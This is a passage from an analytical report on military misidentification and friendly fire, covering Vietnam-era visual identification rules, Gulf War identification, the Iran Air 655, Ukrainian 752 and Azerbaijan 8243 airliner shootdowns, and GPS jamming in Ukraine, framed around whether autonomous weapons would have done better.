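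Here too, the friendly-fire share depends on which aircraft are counted. Friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15Es that the United States lost, or 75 per cent, but those three are less than 4 per cent of the 81 aircraft, including drones, that the Congressional Research Service lists as lost or damaged.

If the Hornet reports are right, a person chose each target and no autonomous weapon was involved. The case is then evidence that people under attack can misidentify friends at close range, and can do so three times in a short engagement. It is not fair evidence against autonomous weapons, and it is only weak evidence for them, since nobody knows what an autonomous weapon would have done in the same situation.

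### Would a machine have known better?

The Gettysburg investigation gives advocates of automation their strongest evidence. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have told the crew that the jets were friendly, and investigators found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team was unable to improve it. Good software could have kept a record of every jet that had taken off and not yet landed. It could have detected that known friendly jets were failing to answer and given less weight to silence, the adjustment that follows from the table above. It would also have kept all this information when the watch changed.

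However, much of the bad information came from software. A machine given the same "unknown" contacts, heading for the carrier on a night of missile attacks, might have reached the same conclusion as the crew. The IFF flaw affected other ships too, so the machine might have made the same mistake on all of them. To prevent this, its designers would have had to include a check on the IFF itself, but engineers discovered the scale of the fault only after the shootdown.

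None of these investigations compared a machine with a crew, and a list of accidents cannot replace such a test. Before that night, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy vessels more than 200 times, and the crews had mostly told missiles from aircraft correctly. A fair trial would give crews and software the same recorded contacts, including some from nights when the IFF was failing. It would count both the friends each would have shot and the missiles each would have let through, since a system that never fires never shoots a friend.

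A machine could also help identify friends without having the power to fire. Suppose a crew wrongly decides to shoot at one friendly aircraft in 10,000, and software that can only raise an objection catches nine in ten of those errors. The rate falls to one in 100,000, though the reduction is smaller if the software and the crew depend on the same faulty IFF. The software will also sometimes object to shooting at a real missile, and a ship facing a salvo may not have the few seconds its crew needs to overrule the objection.

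## Visual identification rules in air combat, from Vietnam to the Gulf War

In 1965–68 and 1972–73, US fighter crews over North Vietnam usually had to see an aircraft before firing at it, although they carried a missile that could hit targets well beyond visual range. They gave up the first shot in return for certainty about the target, the opposite of what advocates of speed recommend. By 1991, over Iraq, US crews could identify aircraft at long range and were again firing from that distance.

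### A missile built to stop bombers

The AIM-7 Sparrow missile homes on radar energy that the launching fighter bounces off the target. According to CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, the Sparrow's designers in the 1950s expected it to defend cities and fleets against Soviet bombers flying high and straight. They expected controllers to know where the friendly aircraft were and steer the fighters, which would fire from 10 nautical miles or more. Over North Vietnam, the targets were small, agile MiG fighters mixed in with American aircraft. *Making a MiG-Killer*, published by Balloons to Drones, shows that US radar stations hardly covered the area where most air combat took place, so controllers often could not tell crews which aircraft were friendly.

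IFF did not solve the problem. On a typical day a few MiGs flew among hundreds of American aircraft, and the electronics of the 1960s failed often, so an aircraft that did not answer an IFF signal was probably American. Richard Hallion, the Air Force's historian, writes in the foreword to Harmer and Anderegg's *The Shootdown of Trigger 4* (2001), an official study, that long-range Sparrow shots were "often more dangerous to other Americans than to the enemy". AirVectors, an aviation history website, describes an early case from April 1965, in which a Navy F-4 Phantom, the main US fighter of the war, went down with both its crew, apparently hit by a wingman's Sparrow.

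Commanders ordered visual identification only at some times and places, but elsewhere crews imposed it on themselves, and either way they lost time. General William Momyer, who commanded the Air Force's operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968, complained that "we forfeited our initial advantage" of detecting a MiG 30 to 35 miles away (Correll, 2019, *Against the MiGs in Vietnam*). A pilot who has not been told where to look is unlikely to spot a fighter until it is about 2.5 nautical miles away. Two jets closing at 900 knots take 30 seconds to get from 10 nautical miles apart, where a Sparrow missile could be fired, to 2.5.

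Waiting to identify the target often made the shot worse, unlike in the duels where the chance of a hit rises with waiting. An Air Force report that Correll quotes found that some crews had flown outside the missile's launch limits by the time they recognised a MiG, and then had to manoeuvre for position at close range. Flying close enough to identify the enemy also gave the enemy a chance to see them. In 112 engagements that the Air Force analysed in the 1970s, 80 per cent of the crews shot down had not known that an attack was coming, so surprise was a great advantage.

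The results were poor by the standards of earlier wars. From July 1967 to March 1968, the United States lost 26 aircraft and shot down 24 MiGs, according to NDU Press (2020). But the MiG pilots had other advantages. Ground controllers directed them closely, and the pilots tended to attack from behind and leave at once.

### How much was the rule and how much the missile?

CSBA compiled the missiles' record by period. The Sidewinder in the last column is a heat-seeking missile for short range.

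| Period | Sparrows fired | Sparrow hits | Sparrow hit rate | Sidewinder hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from pre-war tests | – | – | 71% | 65% |
| 1965–68 | 340 | 27 | 8% | 16% |
| 1972–73 | 272 | 29 | 11% | 19% |
| 1991 (US Air Force) | 67 | 34 | 51% | 67% |

Naval Air Systems Command's 1968 *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* found a similar result for all missile types combined, about one kill for every ten attempts to fire.

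Comparing the Sparrow with the Sidewinder helps to separate the effect of the visual identification rule from that of the Sparrow's own faults. The rule should have had little effect on the Sidewinder, since a pilot had to be close to use it anyway, yet the Sidewinder achieved only about a quarter of its test result in 1965–68. If the Sparrow had fallen short by the same proportion, it would have hit about 17 per cent of the time, but its actual rate was 8 per cent. By this rough estimate, the rule could explain at most about 9 of the 63 percentage points between the Sparrow's test and combat hit rates. The missile itself probably accounts for some of those 9 points, because the Sparrow was more complicated than the Sidewinder and its vacuum-tube electronics were unreliable.

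Crews also fired some Sparrows from beyond visual range, which gives a more direct test. *Promise and Reality* (Higby, 2005), by a US Air Force officer who thought the services had spent too much on long-range combat, counts 33 such shots in 1965–68, with no kills, and 28 in 1971–73, with two. The other Sparrows in its count, fired within visual range, scored 54 kills from 536 shots, or 10 per cent. At that rate, the 61 long-range shots should have produced about six kills rather than two.

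Long-range shots were therefore no better than close ones and probably worse. Higby gives several reasons. The missile often failed, the F-4 had to keep its nose pointed at the target until the missile arrived, and the radar beam could set off a warning in the enemy's cockpit, which gave the pilot time to turn away. Sixty-one shots are a small sample, and crews may have taken them in unusual circumstances, so the true long-range success rate could have been somewhat higher. Still, nothing in the record suggests that the Sparrow would have performed as well in combat as in tests if the visual identification rule had been dropped.

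Dropping the visual identification rule would certainly have put more Americans in danger. Based on interviews with a leading fighter pilot, Higby mentions a slight possibility that one of the two long-range kills was an American F-4.

The ability to shoot from long range still had some value. CSBA reports that it influenced North Vietnamese pilots' tactics and made them less effective, and Higby accepts that a long-range miss can push an enemy into a mistake. But those benefits depend on the enemy believing that the Americans might fire.

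### Reading the enemy's own replies

In 1967 Israel recovered Soviet IFF transponders from MiGs it had shot down. The US Air Force studied them and built a device called Combat Tree, which it had fitted to some F-4s by 1971. North Vietnamese ground radars regularly queried the transponders on their own MiGs to locate them. Combat Tree could pick up the replies or trigger them by sending the query itself. It worked at up to 60 nautical miles, about three times the distance at which the F-4's radar could detect a MiG.

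Detecting replies from MiG transponders reversed the usual risk of IFF. If a MiG's transponder failed, the crew lost a chance to shoot at it, whereas a failure in ordinary IFF could lead them to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

Combat Tree had little effect on long-range kills. Higby counts only two, both in 1971–73, after it arrived. One reason is that few aircraft had it. About eight F-4s carried it at Udorn in Thailand, a main base for hunting MiGs. Crews also had to be sure that no American was in front of them, which was hard because Navy and Air Force fighters came in from different directions on different radio frequencies. Even a well-identified target could take several missiles to shoot down. In February 1972, an F-4 crew hunting at night fired three Sparrows, from about 11, 8 and 6 nautical miles, to shoot down one MiG that a controller had pointed out.

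Harmer and Anderegg reconstructed a fight on 29 July 1972 that shows how Combat Tree worked. The lead F-4 of Cadillac flight used Combat Tree to find a group of MiGs, then lost them just before firing, when a wingman wrongly reported that he had been hit. The crew locked on to another aircraft eight miles ahead, which gave no coded reply. They asked a Navy radar ship whether it was an enemy, and after seven seconds the controller said yes. They tried to fire all four of their Sparrows. One was already known to be faulty, and another's rocket motor did not light. The other two launched at roughly three miles and destroyed a MiG-21, which two wingmen had seen by then.

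Eleven seconds after the second missile exploded, a different F-4, Trigger 4, was hit and went down nearby. Both crew members survived as prisoners. Some pilots came to believe that Cadillac's leader had shot it down, and in the 1990s a researcher thought this highly probable. Almost 29 years after the incident, Harmer and Anderegg's team synchronised five cockpit tape recordings and concluded that a MiG had done it. Trigger 4 was too far away and turning in the wrong direction to have been the target Cadillac fired at from 3 miles. On the way home, Cadillac's leader took some American F-4s for MiGs and moved to attack them, but a closer look let him recognise them before he was in position to fire.

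Better information helped more than long-range firing did. From August 1972 a centre in Thailand, code-named Teaball, combined intelligence from many sources and told crews where the MiGs were and what type they were. Over the next three months the Air Force shot down 20 MiGs and lost four F-4s, Correll reports, a ratio of five to one compared with about two to one over the whole war. Some officers gave more credit to the Navy's radar ship. *The Phantom Menace*, a history thesis (Hankins 2013), concludes that the new control system improved results more than the Navy's Top Gun training did. The whole war had only two confirmed long-range kills, so at least 18 of those 20 MiGs must have been shot down at closer range, where crews who knew the enemy's position could follow the visual identification rule and still win.

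### Two sources over Iraq

The same difficulty existed in 1991. On the first day of the air war, coalition aircraft flew more than 1,300 combat missions into Iraq, and Iraq flew about 100 fighter sorties. As an example, CSBA supposes that IFF failed on 5 per cent of coalition flights. About 65 friendly aircraft would then not have answered IFF, and about four in ten of all the aircraft that did not answer would have been friendly. Four days later, with almost 800 coalition sorties and 25 Iraqi ones, the share would have been six in ten.

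The coalition therefore looked for positive evidence that an aircraft was Iraqi. Much of this evidence came from AWACS, large radar planes whose crews direct fighters by radio. Four of them, three over Saudi Arabia and one over Turkey, could watch aircraft on their take-off runs at about three-quarters of Iraq's air bases. An aircraft that had just left an Iraqi runway was Iraqi, whatever its transponder did. Under the rules of engagement, a pilot could attack anything an AWACS crew had declared hostile.

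Without that declaration, the pilot needed two independent sources of identification. Only the Air Force's F-15C could supply both by itself. It could send IFF queries, which need a reply from the target. Its radar could also recognise types of aircraft without a reply, by measuring the motion of the spinning blades in their engines, which differs from one engine to another.

Requiring two sources helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that IFF gets no reply from 5 per cent of friendly aircraft and that the engine reading mistakes 1 per cent of friendly aircraft for enemies (an invented figure). If the errors are independent, both sources would be wrong about one friendly aircraft in 2,000, or less than one aircraft in the first day's 1,300 missions. The errors of the two Patriot batteries near Karbala probably were not independent. An engine reading also cannot distinguish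 two aircraft of the same type, such as the Mirage F1s flown by both Iraq and France.

CSBA, drawing on detailed interviews with the pilots, counts 16 of 33 victories over Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft, or 48 per cent, as beyond visual range. On average the pilots fired from 10 nautical miles. Higby, who worked from the Air Force's official survey of the war, finds up to 16 of 41 American kills, or 39 per cent. He regards only five as certain, because the survey's wording might also cover kills in which a long-range shot missed before a closer one hit. His total of 41 is larger than CSBA's partly because it includes helicopters and aircraft that crashed without being hit. Even five in six weeks is more than the two that US crews scored in all the years over Vietnam.

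In the Gulf War, no coalition fighter shot down a friendly aircraft, although friendly fire killed many troops on the ground. The coalition lost one aircraft in air combat, an F/A-18 that an Iraqi MiG-25 hit with a long-range missile on the first night.

### The coalition's other advantages

Identification explains why crews were allowed to fire from far away in 1991, but it explains less of their accuracy. Between 1972–73 and 1991, the Sparrow's hit rate rose nearly fivefold, but the Sidewinder's also rose three-and-a-half-fold, and crews did not need long-range identification to use it. Both missiles had new electronics by then, and US crews had better training. CSBA's Sidewinder figure also excludes about 30 missiles that F-16 pilots launched by accident. CSBA reports that 22 of 28 Sparrows hit in long-range fights, but its table covers only fights that ended in a victory, so it leaves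 out salvos that achieved nothing. The Air Force fired 67 Sparrows in all, of which 34 hit, and they brought down 23 aircraft by Higby's count.

The Iraqis also made long-range combat easier. Higby writes that their pilots took no evasive action once a radar had locked on to them, because of either poor training or broken warning equipment. Iraq never threatened the coalition's control of the air, so the AWACS planes could fly continuously. He concludes that long-range combat is most effective when it is least needed.

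A comparison within the 1991 war offers weak evidence that identification rules affected how often missiles scored kills. Higby notes that the rules cleared only the F-15Cs for long-range shots. The F-15Cs scored 23 kills from 67 Sparrows, while Navy and Marine fighters scored one from 21. F-15C crews may have done better because they could shoot earlier, while their targets were still flying steadily. But 21 shots is a small sample, and the services flew different aircraft and met the Iraqis in different circumstances.

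Early warning also mattered to crews without that permission. On the first day, the crew of a Navy radar plane warned Mark Fox, an F/A-18 pilot, of two MiG-21s 15 nautical miles ahead. The MiGs were closing at 1,200 knots and would have reached him in 45 seconds. Within 20 seconds, he and a colleague had shot down both. Fox had to decide quickly, and he could because the radar crew had already found the MiGs.

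An encounter in January 1999 is close to a test of identification without the other advantages. Two Iraqi MiG-25s entered a no-fly zone in southern Iraq and pointed their radars at two American F-15s, which left little doubt that they were Iraqi. The F-15s fired four missiles, and two Navy F-14s then fired two of the most expensive air-to-air missiles ever made. All six missed. Better identification let crews fire from long range again, but whether they hit still depended on the missile and on what the target did.

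### The Black Hawks

On 14 April 1994 two Air Force F-15s were patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where the rules required them to look at an aircraft before attacking it. They found two helicopters flying low and sent IFF queries. The helicopters were using the wrong code for that area, and the encrypted Mode 4 query did not produce a lasting reply, for reasons investigators never settled. The lead pilot flew past at several times the helicopters' speed and identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. His wingman also made a pass and radioed that he saw two aircraft, which the leader took as agreement. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks, and their external fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds. The F-15s shot down both and killed all 26 people on board.

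The helicopters were no threat to the F-15s, and about eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shots, so lack of time does not explain the mistake. The F-15s were supposed to be the first coalition aircraft in the zone that morning, so the pilots expected any helicopter they met to be Iraqi. The lack of an IFF reply fit that expectation, and they did not correct it on a fast pass from the side. The wingman's look was hardly an independent check, because he had already heard his leader's identification.

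The pilots were also in radio contact with an AWACS. Its crew had tracked the Black Hawks earlier that morning and labelled them as friendly. When the F-15 pilots reported Hinds, a controller on the AWACS acknowledged the report, and nobody objected.

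## Airliners shot down by air defences on high alert

The F-15 pilots over northern Iraq killed people on their own side, but when air defences shoot down an airliner, most of the dead are civilians, often from countries with no part in the fighting. The harm to the state that fired is mainly political. People decided to fire in each shootdown described here, so these cases show what crews do when they expect an attack, have little time and cannot tell what they are looking at, not how an autonomous weapon would behave. A machine would not be nervous, but it would have the same short time and the same poor identification.

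### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, a half-hour trip according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). Seven minutes later the cruiser destroyed the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He could compare what the crew reported with tapes from Vincennes's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles. The tapes recorded radar measurements and most operators' button presses.

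The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft share, and US intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. The airliner took off 27 minutes late and flew straight towards the ship. It was also about three nautical miles off the centre line of its air corridor. The captain, Will Rogers, thought this unusual, although the corridor was 20 miles wide.

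| Time (UTC) | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | An operator reports a military code, and the label becomes F-14 |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers had planned to fire at this distance but waits |
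| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Soon afterwards operators report a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing, 385 knots | Missiles leave the ship, and some operators recall about 7,800 feet |

The F-14 label came from a misplaced IFF reading. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF indicator's listening zone did not follow the target unless he moved it by hand, so it stayed where the aircraft had been. Radio signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather, so the indicator probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, whose code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Unlike the USS Gettysburg error in 2024, which involved a missing reply from a friendly aircraft, this one involved a genuine reply from a different aircraft.

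A petty officer reported the airliner's altitude correctly until it was about 15 miles away, then, in the last half-minute, began to say that it was descending and speeding up. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the petty officer's own screen must have shown a steady climb. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats repeated the report as fact without checking the display in front of him.

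### Why the crew misread correct data

Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of an explanation unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The petty officer was certain that an F-14 was attacking and ignoring warnings, and an attacker might well dive. He also thought the officer formally in charge of the air-defence team was inexperienced and weak, so he took the lead, and the others accepted what he said.

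Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake, in which the petty officer read out only the distance, which was shrinking, and his listeners took the falling numbers for altitude. The display made this kind of mistake easy because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, the crew had to find its altitude on a small read-out and remember the previous figure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the main screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

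*The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines whether the crew confused two track numbers. Vincennes first followed the airliner as track 4474 and later as 4131. Fogarty's timeline shows that about two minutes before the launch, 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. Anyone who had called up the old number would have seen accurate figures for the wrong aircraft. The altitudes do not match, however. The distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet when an operator looked at it, and Fogarty traced the reported 7,800 feet to the airliner itself, half a minute after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

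Later researchers moved away from stress as the main cause. A 1992 thesis by Kristen Dotterway, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, looks instead at the ship's organisation and circumstances. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people decide under pressure, doubted that the crew's reasoning was biased and put more weight on the poor information they had. The Navy meanwhile set up a long research programme on tactical decisions under stress. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, another study of the case, argues that investigators should change how they reconstruct such events because there are so many rival interpretations.

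Which of these explanations is right affects what automation could have fixed. Expectation would probably not have led software to report a dive that wasn't happening. But software could attach an IFF reply to the wrong aircraft, or mix up two tracks, as easily as a person could.

### Whether more time or a machine would have helped

Reviewers gave different estimates of how long Captain Rogers had to decide. Fogarty counted three minutes and 40 seconds from when Rogers learned of the possible threat to when he decided to fire. Crist thought Rogers really had less than a minute, because he was occupied with the gun battle and one of the ship's two guns had jammed.

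A minute was enough time for the crew of Vincennes to read a number on a screen. Two minutes or more before the launch, an officer stood up and told the captain, Rogers, that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, sailors decided that the contact was probably a flight carrying pilgrims, and their captain judged that it was no threat to his ship. Sides had the easier task, because the airliner was flying past and nobody was attacking the ship. Still, the crew of Vincennes failed to use information that was available in time to spare the airliner.

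Waiting longer was also risky. An F-14 would have had to come within two nautical miles to drop ordinary bombs, but officers believed that F-14s might carry Iran's air-launched missiles, which could be fired from up to 13 miles away. No US fighter was close enough to identify the aircraft visually.

The best argument for automation is Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. Crowe was more doubtful. He argued that without the F-14 label the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, so an automatic weapon's decision would have depended on its rule for firing. If it fired at any unidentified aircraft that came close and ignored warnings, it would have destroyed the airliner too. If it required evidence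 of a descent or a military code, it would have held fire, but an Iranian pilot using a civilian code might then have reached the ship.

An aircraft's failure to answer warnings was weak evidence that it was hostile. The ship sent nine warnings, five of them on a military frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian distress channel, and the messages did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. He proposed that ships include the aircraft's transponder code in their warnings. Warnings could also endanger aircraft. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had obeyed a US warship's order to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

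More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf, so any given aircraft was far more likely to be an airliner. Fogarty concluded that US naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". Faster weapons widen that gap unless identification also improves.

Fogarty recommended no discipline, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the one letter of censure that Crist had issued. Carlucci also announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

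### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defences were on alert for an American counterattack. Iran had not closed its airspace to civilian flights.

According to the final report that Iran's civil aviation authority published in 2021, the crew of a Tor, a short-range missile system, had moved their vehicle and failed to realign its radar with north. Its bearings were wrong by about 107 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator reported the object, but the message did not reach his command centre. The rules required him to get approval before firing, but he launched a missile without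 it and a second less than a minute later. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, a commander of the Revolutionary Guards, said that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

On this account the machine's data misled the operator, the reverse of what happened on Vincennes. An autonomous launcher with the same misaligned radar would have received the same false data, and it could have fired without breaking a rule. If its designers had included such a check, it might have detected that the object was climbing and flying much too slowly for a cruise missile, which the operator could also have noticed.

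Several governments found Iran's explanation incomplete. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but blamed senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open and for recklessness. An Ontario judge ruled in a civil case that the shootdown was intentional.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

The most recent of the three cases is the least clear. On 25 December 2024 an Embraer 190 was flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, where air defences were firing at Ukrainian drones. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İki yıl önce düşen Azerbaycan uçağına ilişkin yeni görüntüler ortaya çıktı* gives this sequence of events. The aircraft lost its GPS signal, and its attempts to land in thick fog failed. At about 08:13 two nearby explosions sent fragments through the fuselage, and all three hydraulic systems failed. The pilots crossed the Caspian Sea steering only with engine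 thrust, but the aircraft crashed near Aktau, in Kazakhstan, about 75 minutes after the explosions. Thirty-eight of the 67 people on board died.

Preliminary findings pointed to a Russian Pantsir-S, a short-range gun and missile system, according to Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026). Electronic jamming had reportedly cut the airliner's communications and made it disappear from radar. If so, jamming meant to stop drones also removed information that could have shown the airliner was harmless.

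Nobody has officially explained what the Pantsir crew saw, how long they had or who ordered the shot. In 2025 the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published unverified papers, which it attributed to the crew's commander, describing an order to fire and fog too thick to see through. In October 2025 Russian president Vladimir Putin said two Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft, and mentioned both technical faults in the air defences and a Ukrainian drone. Вести.UZ's *Москва и Баку закрыли тему крушения самолёта AZAL* (2026), a Russian-language news report, attributes the crash to the accidental triggering of an air-defence system. That could mean a malfunction or a mistaken decision, and the two would have very different implications for automatic mode.

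Kazakhstan leads the technical investigation, with Azerbaijani and Russian experts on its commission. It published an interim report on 29 December 2025, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026). In spring 2026, the transport ministry said the investigation was still open, according to Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026).

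### Other airliners

Crews have also shot down airliners under less extreme time pressure. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter destroyed Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing 269 people. Soviet controllers had tracked it on and off for more than two hours and suspected it was an American spy plane. It was about to leave Soviet airspace, so they had little time left to act. In July 2014 a Buk missile fired from territory held by Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. A Dutch court concluded that the crew probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft.

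Air defences do not appear to have shot down another airliner in 2025 or 2026. There was a near case in autumn 2026, when someone attacked the captain of a FlyDubai aircraft in the cockpit. Israeli sources in CBS News' *Israel was prepared to shoot down FlyDubai plane after attack on captain* (2026) said that Israel had been ready to carry out a long-practised protocol. Israel had to judge whether somebody meant to use the aircraft as a weapon. Better identification would not have helped, because Israel already knew which aircraft it was.

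### What the shooters paid

Iran faced the sharpest protest at home. Only days before Flight 752 was shot down, huge crowds had mourned General Qassem Soleimani, whom a US strike had killed. Iran denied responsibility for three days, and when it admitted the truth, people in Tehran and other cities demonstrated against their own leaders. Much of the anger was about the lie, which a better weapon would not have prevented. The United States faced a smaller backlash of this kind in 1988. Crowe first said that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on every point.

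The shootdown of Malaysia Airlines 17 had the clearest effect on sanctions. European governments had hesitated to impose economic sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, but within two weeks they agreed to restrict its banks, arms trade and oil industry. The shootdown probably determined the timing, though Russia's continuing support for the separatists might have led to similar measures later. After Korean Air Lines 007 was shot down, several Western governments suspended flights by the Soviet airline Aeroflot, and President Reagan found it easier to win support for military spending.

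Compensation has been slow but affordable. The United States settled with Iran in 1996 for $61.8 million, or about $213,000 per passenger, without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault. Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down the Iranian airliner, had cost around a billion dollars. Iran offered $150,000 for each victim of Flight 752, and a Canadian court awarded C$107 million to a few families. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023. In the Malaysian case, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence, and the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in 2025. Such judgments are hard to enforce, but they prolong disputes for years.

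Russia also damaged its previously good relations with neighbouring Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, publicly accused Moscow of hiding the truth, and his country's airline suspended flights to several Russian cities. Other disputes also deepened the quarrel during 2025. The two governments agreed on compensation in April 2026, and by June a Russian deputy foreign minister was calling the matter closed.

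A country whose air defences have hit an airliner also loses air traffic, because foreign airlines avoid its airspace, as many avoided Iran's in 2020. Closing the airspace before an expected attack also costs money and disrupts travel, but it keeps airliners out of the crews' view and would probably have saved Flight 752.

No state in these cases lost a war because it shot down an airliner. The state that fired suffered most when the victims' governments had economic power over it or when it lied, and least when it was a superpower or could settle with a weaker neighbour. It is therefore too strong to say that such a state "defeats itself", but an army that repeated these errors at machine speed could not assume that each would do it as little harm as the last.

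### Iran Air 655 and the 1988 ceasefire

Mistakenly shooting down Flight 655 may even have helped the United States, which wanted Iran to accept the UN ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq. Iran had refused for a year but accepted about two weeks after the shootdown, and some historians think the shootdown contributed. On their account, Iranian leaders did not believe that so advanced a warship could make such a mistake. They took it as a sign that the United States was prepared to enter the war openly on Iraq's side, and the pragmatists among them could use it to argue for peace.

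Iran accepted a ceasefire soon after the shootdown, but it was already losing the war. Iraq had recaptured the Faw peninsula and other ground since April, its missiles had hit Tehran, and its forces were using chemical weapons. The US Navy had sunk or badly damaged three Iranian warships in April. Iran's commanders were telling Ayatollah Khomeini they could not win without far more equipment. The shootdown probably brought the decision forward or made it easier to defend, and there is little reason to think Iran would otherwise have fought on for long.

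Any benefit also depended on the Iranians misreading an accident as a threat. A state whose weapons fire by mistake cannot control how its enemy interprets the mistake, and the same misreading can lead a government to retaliate. When a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie that December, investigators at first suspected that Iran had ordered the bombing in revenge for the downed airliner, although a court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer.

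## Jamming, false signals and misleading inputs

Nobody tricked the crews who fired by mistake at Karbala, near Tehran or in the Red Sea. A good test score does little to predict the errors an enemy can cause deliberately, because it averages over the conditions the testers happened to include. Suppose software that recognises vehicles is right 99 per cent of the time in clear air, which makes up 95 per cent of the test images, and 19 per cent of the time in smoke, which makes up the rest. Its overall score is 95 per cent. An enemy who makes smoke during half of all attacks cuts that to 59 per cent, and one who always makes smoke cuts it to 19 per cent, without any change to the software. Testers could publish a separate score for each condition, but only for conditions they had thought of.

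### Lost and false satellite navigation

Many guided weapons navigate by GPS. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites and calculates its position. The signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so an enemy can jam them by drowning them out with noise, or spoof them by transmitting imitations. When a weapon loses the signal, it falls back on sensors that track its own movement, and its position error grows slowly. When it accepts a false signal, it can steer to the wrong place without detecting the error.

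The clearest field evidence comes from Ukraine's use of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that flies to GPS coordinates entered before firing. Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post, written between autumn 2023 and April 2024, put its hit rate above 50 per cent in early 2023 and below 10 per cent some months later, and attributed the fall to Russian jamming. The New York Times also saw one of the reports, and The Japan Times (2024) carried its account. According to Kyiv Post, the study covered nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, and the hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August. A gun crew therefore needed about two shells per hit in January and about 17 in August.

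The exact size of the fall is uncertain. The Ukrainian researchers cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that nobody observed where many of them landed. The reported cost of a hit also rose only sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, while the hit rates imply a ninefold rise. Jamming may not be the only cause, since guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS. Kyiv Post suggests that crews may have entered the wrong target height or skipped steps to save time, so haste may have caused some of the misses.

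Excalibur's record shows how quickly an enemy can make a weapon ineffective, even one that worked well at first. It is not evidence of whether a machine can tell a tank from a bus, because Excalibur does not choose its targets.

Bombs fitted with JDAM, an American guidance kit, also became less accurate, then partly recovered. Ukraine first used them in February 2023, and within weeks they were missing by anything from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May. Russian forces stepped up their jamming, and the hit rate reached its low point in July, but The Washington Post reports that it was above 60 per cent for much of the year. The US Air Force expects half of these bombs to land within 30 metres of the target even without GPS, provided the aircraft gives them a good starting position. A lost signal alone does not easily explain misses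 of a kilometre. The bombs may have followed false signals, or Ukraine's Soviet-built jets may have given them poor data at release.

A single jammer can also spoil a whole salvo because it covers an area. One Ukrainian battalion commander told the Post that he watched through a reconnaissance drone as every rocket in a strike near Bakhmut missed. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked its allies for M26 rockets, an older unguided type that scatters small bombs over a wide area and was more dependable than guided rockets under heavy jamming.

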